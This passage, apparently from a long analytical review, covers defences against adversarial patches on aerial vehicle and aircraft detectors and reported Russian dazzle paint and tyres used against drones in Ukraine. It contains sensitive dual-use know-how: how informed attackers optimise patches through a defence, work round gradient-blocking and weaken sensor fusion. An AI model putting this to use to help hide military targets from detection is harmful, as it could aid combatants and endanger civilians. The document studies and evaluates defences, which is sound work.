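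With the defence, the optimised patch's success rate fell from 84% to 59%. A plain grey square hid 53% of the vehicles without any defence, so most of the remaining problem is probably that the network has to guess what the patch covers. In the repaired images, the vehicle shows faintly through the patch. Pathak and colleagues also trained a similar network to black out the patches, but this was not an adequate defence, which fits the limit on masking. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, a 2023 study of traffic signs, also replaces the patch with content inferred from its surroundings.

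The 2024 paper does not report the AP on unpatched images with the repair switched on. This matters because a network that redraws every image might blur small vehicles or paint over real markings. The physical test used printed patches on 1:50-scale toy cars, photographed from heights equivalent to about 15 to 90 metres. The paper shows one car from this test that the detector missed before the repair and found afterwards, but gives no success rate.

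### Training the detector on patched vehicles

Adversarial training uses attacked images with correct labels to teach the network to find the object despite the attack. The strict form computes a new attack against the current network at every training step. *IPG* calls this impractical for detectors, partly because a patch can appear in so many places. Computing one patch can take many hours, and training a detector can take many thousands of steps.

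*ARMOR* replaces the computed patches with random ones. The team first trained a YOLOv3 car detector in the usual way on 780 images of one street. They then blacked out everything outside the cars' boxes and put a square of random colours on each car. This was meant to make the detector rely on the car and ignore the background and whatever lies on the roof. In the last stage, they added the unmasked images back, because a detector trained only on blacked-out scenes tends to treat anything that isn't black as a car.

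The table gives the average confidence for the real cars, so higher is better for the defender. The usual threshold is 0.5. "Fine-tuned" means trained on images of the site, but without the new steps.

| Scene | Patch | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street | Made for the undefended detector | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Side street | Made for the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
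| Side street, printed | Made for the undefended detector | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Car park from a drone | None | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park from a drone | Made for the undefended detector | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Car park from a drone | Made for the detector under test | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Toy cars in motion | None | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Toy cars in motion, printed | Made for the undefended detector | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

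This is the strongest published result for a defence on aerial images, and the printed and digital tests agree. One drawback is that the detector's confidence in the toy-car test was only 0.65 without a patch. The team suspects that the detector had overfitted to the appearance of stationary cars. The method also needs labelled images from each site (541 for the car park), which are easier to collect for an operator watching one street than for an operator flying over unfamiliar ground.

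Random patches contributed less than the black backgrounds. On the side street, adding random patches to the training raised the detector's confidence against a patch made for it from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding images with black backgrounds raised it to 0.59. By then false alarms had lowered the AP on clean images to 0.64, but the last training stage restored it to 1.00. The ground strips of Du and colleagues had little effect on the finished detector, whose confidence was still 0.78.

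The ordinary fine-tuned detector also did better than its confidence scores suggest. Against a patch made for it, its average score was only 0.14, but its AP was 0.95. The hidden cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the street, so an operator could have recovered most of them by lowering the threshold, with few extra false alarms. This may work only for a fixed camera whose background the detector already knows, but it is easy to do, which makes it the first baseline to compare with a more elaborate defence.

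### When the attacker knows about the defence

An ordinary patch shows how a defence copes with an attacker who is unaware of it. An informed attacker puts the defence into the optimisation:

P* = argmin E[L(D(A(P, x, t)))]

A(P, x, t) is again the photograph with the transformed patch in it, and D is the defence applied to the photograph before it reaches the detector. For the repair network of Pathak and colleagues, the attacker would optimise for patterns that the autoencoder leaves intact or redraws as something harmful. The gradient can pass through an autoencoder as easily as through a detector, so the operator can infer little about the new patch from a low success rate for the original. For robust training, D leaves the photograph unchanged and the attacker optimises the patch using the detector's retrained weights.

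Some defences block the gradient that attackers use to improve a patch, without removing the underlying weakness. For example, a patch finder that marks each pixel as either patch or not patch has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. *PatchZero* (2023) describes the usual workaround, which is to use the real mask when calculating the loss and a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. An attack that skips this step may fail only because it has no usable gradient, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. *PatchZero* trains its patch finder first on ordinary patches and then on patches computed with the finder in place. The paper reports that the finder learned to detect these adapted patches, though an attacker can still adapt again after training ends.

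In tests by Zheng and colleagues, informed attacks got past SAC easily, while PAD held up relatively well. They attribute PAD's resilience partly to the complexity of SAM, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. This is limited reassurance, because someone may find a better way to optimise. Their explanation for two other defences is more convincing. Those defences look for strong internal activations or for dense, irregular detail, and a patch can avoid these signs only by becoming less effective.

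Among the aerial studies, *ARMOR* tests its own training method against several versions of an informed attack. The original version left the detector's average confidence at 0.62. Changing the optimiser raised this to 0.66, minimising the mean score instead of the maximum lowered it to 0.52, and starting from random colours lowered it to 0.48. The last figure is just under the usual threshold, so the best attack would probably hide a good share of the cars. The team changed one thing at a time, and combining changes might lower confidence further. They printed only the patch made for the undefended detector, so nobody has yet tested an informed attack on this defence in the field.

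The same paper compares PAD, JPEG compression and a smoothing method on the street images, and calls those tests defence-aware too, but the patches were optimised against the fine-tuned detector alone. All three defences still failed, with average confidences of 0.30 or less, so an attacker would not have needed to know about them. JPEG compression helped against random colours, whose fine detail it removes, but not against the smoother optimised patch. Pathak and colleagues' 2024 paper reports no test with an informed attacker.

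### Certified defences and the patches they cover

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a particular object. Such defences cover different parts of the image until one of the covers must have hidden the patch. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) does this for image classifiers by moving a blank square over the picture and classifying each version. If the square is sufficiently larger than the patch, it hides the patch completely in several versions, so the attacker cannot influence how those are classified. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a chosen patch size. The tests used very small pictures of single objects, such as digits and clothes.

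*ObjectSeeker* (2022) extends the idea to detectors without assuming a particular patch size. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest. At least one of these masked images should exclude the patch and still show part of the object. *ObjectSeeker* then merges the detections from all the masked images and removes duplicates.

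A patch in the middle of an aircraft is hard to handle. If the patch is 0.2 times as wide as the aircraft's bounding box, a line along the patch's edge leaves at most 40% of the aircraft's width in view, and the detector has to recognise the aircraft from one wing. There may also be no line at that edge. Thirty lines across a 1,024-pixel image are 33 pixels apart, while a 15-metre fighter at 30 centimetres per pixel is only 50 pixels wide, so the nearest usable line could leave just a wingtip in view. More lines would help, but each one requires more runs of the detector.

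Several patches in one image are also harder to defend against, because a single cover has to remove all of them. Jing and colleagues tested *ObjectSeeker* on photographs in which almost every visible person carried a patch, and YOLOv3's mAP was 42.31% with the defence and 44.07% without it. An airfield with a patch on every aircraft would present a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues used only one or two patches per image, and *ObjectSeeker* raised YOLOv3's AP from about 30% to 69%. PAD and NutNet reached 80% or more under the same attack, but without a guarantee.

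DetectorGuard, another certified method, compares the detector's boxes with separate evidence that an object is present. It raises an alert when the two disagree but does not remove the patch, which could suit a system in which a person reviews the findings anyway. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), DetectorGuard reduces performance on clean images by less than 1% in three collections of everyday and street photographs. No published certification appears to cover aircraft or vehicles seen from above.

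### Other frames and other sensors

A drone usually photographs an object many times, and a patch has to work in every frame to keep the object hidden. Suppose a patch hides a car in 90% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the car in all 20 frames of a sequence would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the real chance over one second of video could be close to 90%. Frames taken from another direction or height, or at another time of day, are more useful for detecting the car.

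Van Etten cites a 2017 paper which concluded that adversarial attacks on vehicle detection in video are a minor concern because distance and angle keep changing. That was before researchers routinely trained patches under random changes of size and angle, but more recent evidence gives the idea some support. In the printed tests by Zheng and colleagues, a detector's AP for people rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres. In *ARMOR*'s printed test, the fine-tuned detector's confidence averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some scores must have been above 0.5. Software that follows a car from frame to frame could use the frames where the detector finds the car to keep track of it. Published tests of this defence against aerial patches are hard to find.

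A second sensor helps if the patch doesn't affect it. A thermal camera records heat, so the printed colours should matter little, although a sheet could still cover a warm engine. Radar responds to shape and material, so it should be even less sensitive to ink. The benefit depends on how the software combines the results. Suppose a patch leaves the ordinary detector finding 10% of aircraft while a thermal detector finds 80%, and their errors are independent. If the software reports anything that either detector finds, it will find 1 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 82%, of the aircraft. If it requires both to agree, a rule meant to reduce false alarms, it will find only 8%, which makes the patch more effective than it was against the ordinary detector alone.

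Attackers can also target the added sensor. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) lists a defence against physical patches that hide people from infrared detectors, and CDUPatch attacks visible and infrared detection together. *Adversarial Attack on 3D Fused Sensory Data in Drone Surveillance* applies a patch to combined data from a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These attacks are harder because the attacker has to control temperature or shape as well as colour. No published field test seems to have tried a printed patch against a drone with both an ordinary camera and a thermal or radar sensor, so it is unknown how much harder it would be to hide an aircraft from one.

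## Painted vehicles in the war in Ukraine: what reported use does and does not show

No public report seems to describe an armed force using an optimised patch against aerial detection. The closest known practices are from the war in Ukraine, where Russian forces have laid tyres on parked aircraft since 2023 and Russian trucks appeared in bold black-and-white paint in late May 2026. Most outside observers think both are meant to confuse target-detection software. Nobody has published a measurement of the patterns' effect or shown that a computer designed them.

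### Striped trucks

*Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs on Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks. One has roughly straight stripes like a zebra's, and the other has leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. The white paint may lie directly on the standard dark green or on a coat of black.

A Russian military blogger, not the army, stated the aim of the stripes. According to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost from France 24, the blogger captioned a photograph of a striped truck "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones". James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, thought this explanation was almost certainly right. The Russian news site Lenta.ru relied on Newdick's American assessment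 and cited no Russian test.

The timing fits this explanation. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Ukraine had just stepped up its attacks on Russian supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front. These attacks quadrupled between February and May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, and the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on logistics vehicles in May alone. Many of the attacks used the Hornet, an American-made drone that reportedly costs about 5,000 dollars. It has a range of 150 to 190 kilometres, recognises objects optically and can lock on to a target by itself, according to UNIAN's *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet, що влаштували "логістичний локдаун"*.

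### Tyres on aircraft

Satellite pictures from 2023 show tyres on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base. DroneXL (2024) later reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of the Tu-95s at Olenya, an Arctic base. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to shield the aircraft from small drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) favours another explanation, that they confuse missiles that compare the camera's view with stored pictures of a target. Ukraine had acquired missiles with infrared seekers of this kind around that time.

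The War Zone presented this explanation as confirmed by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. The transcript of her remarks, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), supports a weaker claim. At a public discussion on 13 September 2024, Moore explained why soldiers should be able to retrain computer-vision models themselves. As a "classic unclassified example", she said that when a plane has tyres on top of its wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She attributed the change of appearance to "the adversary" and did not mention Russia in this passage, although the moderator had just brought up Russian tactics. She gave no figures and did not name any model.

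Her remark is good evidence that an informed official believed tyres could disturb such models, but weak evidence of why Russian crews put them there. A crew could also have hoped for both effects.

### How paint differs from a patch

Geert De Cubber of the Belgian military academy told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. For Russian vehicles, the learned features would probably include dark green paint and the "Z" that marks many of them. A striped truck lacks some of these features. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, described such a truck as "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the training images.

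Unlike painted stripes, an adversarial patch is found by searching for a pattern that lowers a particular detector's score. YOLOv3, for example, converts a sum to an objectness score. Suppose a truck's shape contributes 1.0 to this sum and its colour and markings 1.2, giving a total of 2.2 and a score of 0.90. If stripes remove the contribution of colour and markings, the sum falls to 1.0 and the score to 0.73, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still finds the truck. An optimised patch could leave both contributions in place and add −2.5, which would lower the score to 0.43. Stripes might also lower the sum by breaking up the truck's outline, but only by luck, because nobody adjusted them to do so.

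In this respect, the stripes resemble the random-colour control patches in the experiments. The effects of those patches ranged from almost nothing to the loss of most of a detector's mAP. None covered a whole vehicle, so the results don't show how the stripes affect detection.

No source shows that the truck patterns were computed. Newdick calls the paint an improvised response, and Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) describes it as spray paint. The simple shapes don't rule out computation, since the computed patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* also consist of plain coloured areas. But a computed pattern would have to be copied accurately onto the right parts of each truck, and no evidence of stencils or printed wraps has emerged.

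An Economist article, published in Spanish by Infobae as *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), compared the stripes with earlier adversarial examples, including a plastic turtle that a computer classified as a rifle. Researchers had designed the turtle's pattern to cause that error, so although the example shows that machine vision can fail in strange ways, it is not evidence that arbitrary stripes make it fail.

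Paint has practical advantages over a patch. A crew does not need a copy of the enemy's detector, and the pattern is visible from every side. Broad stripes also remain visible in coarse images. At a ground sampling distance of 15 centimetres, a stripe 30 centimetres wide is still two pixels wide, but most of the detail in a printed patch would be lost.

### Harder for software, easier for people

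Experts broadly agree that the paint will not fool a person. A zebra-striped truck on a green or brown background stands out more than an ordinary one, so Newdick thinks the paint is useful only where no human is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. He supposes it is meant for the phase when a drone searches for targets on its own. According to Infobae, people still fly most combat drones remotely.

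Whether the paint helps therefore depends on how many of the drones use software to find targets. Suppose that software finds 80% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, while people watching the video find 30% of plain trucks and 60% of striped ones. If one drone in five searches by software, the drones find 40% of the plain trucks and 56% of the striped ones, so the paint does harm. If four in five do, they find 70% of the plain trucks and 44% of the striped ones, so the paint helps. With these invented figures, the paint begins to help when about 43% of the drones search by software. The real figures are unknown, but the same paint could be a mistake in 2026 and sensible later if more drones search by software.

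Fast Company calls the stripes useless against a thermal camera, while Newdick says more cautiously that infrared sensors may not be affected, especially at longer wavelengths. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, says much depends on how a drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express said, and Vesti.bg repeated, that an operator using a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes, in which case the paint would neither protect the truck nor give it away.

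Some Ukrainian analysts reject the idea. According to UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, they say that First World War "dazzle" paint was designed to mislead optical rangefinders, worked only for large ships at long distances, and makes almost no sense against machine vision, which operates on different principles. This is a fair objection to the historical comparison, but it doesn't answer Humphreys, whose argument depends only on a truck looking unfamiliar, not on an enemy misjudging its course.

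The historical evidence that dazzle paint protected ships is weak. Fast Company cites a British Admiralty analysis from 1918 in which submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and unpainted ships on 1.12%. When torpedoes hit, 43% of the painted ships sank, compared with 54% of the unpainted ones. The article finds a clearer benefit in American figures, which count 78 unpainted and 18 painted merchant ships sunk in 1918, but these are weak evidence without the number of each kind at sea.

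### How long a pattern would last

Humphreys expects any one design to work only briefly. The detector's developers would need to retrain it on thousands of images of striped vehicles, but the Russians could then change the paint, and the developers would have to retrain it again. The swirls that followed the first stripes may already be such a change.

The outcome depends on which side adapts faster. Moore warned that if retraining takes six months, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day. Gregory Allen, the moderator, cited a colleague's view that models for Ukraine need to change every week because Russian tactics change that often. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports military technology, told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia. He has an interest in saying so, and he declined to give RFE/RL any details.

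Developers can use software to paint stripes on vehicles in existing images, so they may not need thousands of photographs of real striped trucks. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) examines a similar problem for other kinds of camouflage. Its real training set has only 24 images for each of 15 types of military vehicle, and its test images include vehicles under foliage, netting and multi-spectral camouflage. The researchers observe that the vehicles generally remain visible in these close-up, ground-level pictures, so the main difficulty is telling similar types apart. The study did not test stripes, but if the same is true of them, a detector might still find a striped truck without recognising it as a Ural. In aerial images, where the truck appears much smaller, the detector could also miss it altogether.

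Retraining could even make painted vehicles easier to find. Newdick points out that a drone could be trained to detect the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

### No measured effect

By early October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a test of the striped trucks or compared their losses with those of ordinary trucks. Newdick wrote in June that their effectiveness remained to be seen. In July, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) repeated Humphreys's argument that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, again without a measurement.

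Later reports concern the drones and don't mention the paint. On 1 August a Russian soldier told the state news agency TASS that trucks now stopped 40 kilometres from the front because of drones (*Боец Воган сообщил о попытках ВСУ маскировать дроны под птиц*). Smaller vehicles carried supplies for the next 20 kilometres, and soldiers covered the rest on foot or on quad bikes. In the autumn, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian officer wrote that the Russians were gradually learning to counter the Hornet drone, but he did not credit paint. UA.News' *Ukrainian Hornet drones attack Russian trucks on the route to Crimea* describes further strikes on trucks on the R-280 road. Paint had evidently not made the roads safe, but it may still have saved some trucks.

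Video of strikes can't show whether the paint works, because a truck that a drone failed to notice doesn't appear in the attacker's footage. The 130 strikes in May would be informative only if someone knew how many painted and unpainted trucks had used the same roads. A controlled flight over one truck before and after painting would provide better evidence than combat footage.

### Optimised patches outside the laboratory

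The nearest reported use of computed patterns is civilian and aimed at cameras on the ground. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, describes clothing and car wraps by the security researcher Bill Swearingen, whose patterns can hinder some surveillance algorithms. The Voronoi study shows military interest in such patterns, but as research rather than deployment. It presents adversarial camouflage as a possible capability for friendly forces, a threat in enemy hands, and a way for armies to test their own detectors.

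The sources reviewed here also include no documented case of smugglers using an optimised patch to hide a vehicle or boat from aerial detection. The lack of public cases doesn't prove that nobody uses such patches, because an army or a smuggler would have good reason to keep a working one secret. But all the measured evidence still comes from researchers.

### Who gains and who is harmed

If the paint hides a vehicle, it first benefits the people inside and the forces the vehicle supplies, and it harms the people those forces attack. Either side can in principle use the method. According to Infobae, some Russian drones now carry dazzle paint too, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. If the paint fails to hide a truck, the crew are in more danger because it has made the truck more conspicuous.

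Civilians are at risk because they share the roads with military traffic. De Cubber told RFE/RL that developers deliberately keep military detectors narrow so that one trained on military buses won't generalize to school buses. This also makes an unfamiliar truck easier to hide. If developers broaden the detector to include striped trucks, or operators lower its threshold, it may detect those trucks but also flag more civilian vehicles.

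Suppose 200 civilian vehicles use a road in a day, and lowering the detector's threshold raises the share it mistakes for military trucks from 1% to 5%. The number of mistakes rises from two to ten. An operator who correctly rejects nine of those ten would wrongly approve one. If the drone instead attacks whatever the detector flags, all ten vehicles become targets.

Accounts differ on how far this applies to the Hornet. Some experts have suggested that it can find and strike targets on its own, but Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. According to the broadcaster, an operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack. One person might supervise several drones this way, with less time to check each target.

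No one can correct the course of a missile that searches for aircraft by itself after launch. Tyres on an aircraft might save it, but the missile's programming would determine where it went instead. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft on the concrete at its bases, apparently to draw missiles to empty ground. A similar trick with lorries would be more dangerous to bystanders. If drones learned to treat stripes as proof of a military target, anyone could turn a civilian lorry into a decoy by painting stripes on it, whether or not the driver knew what they meant.
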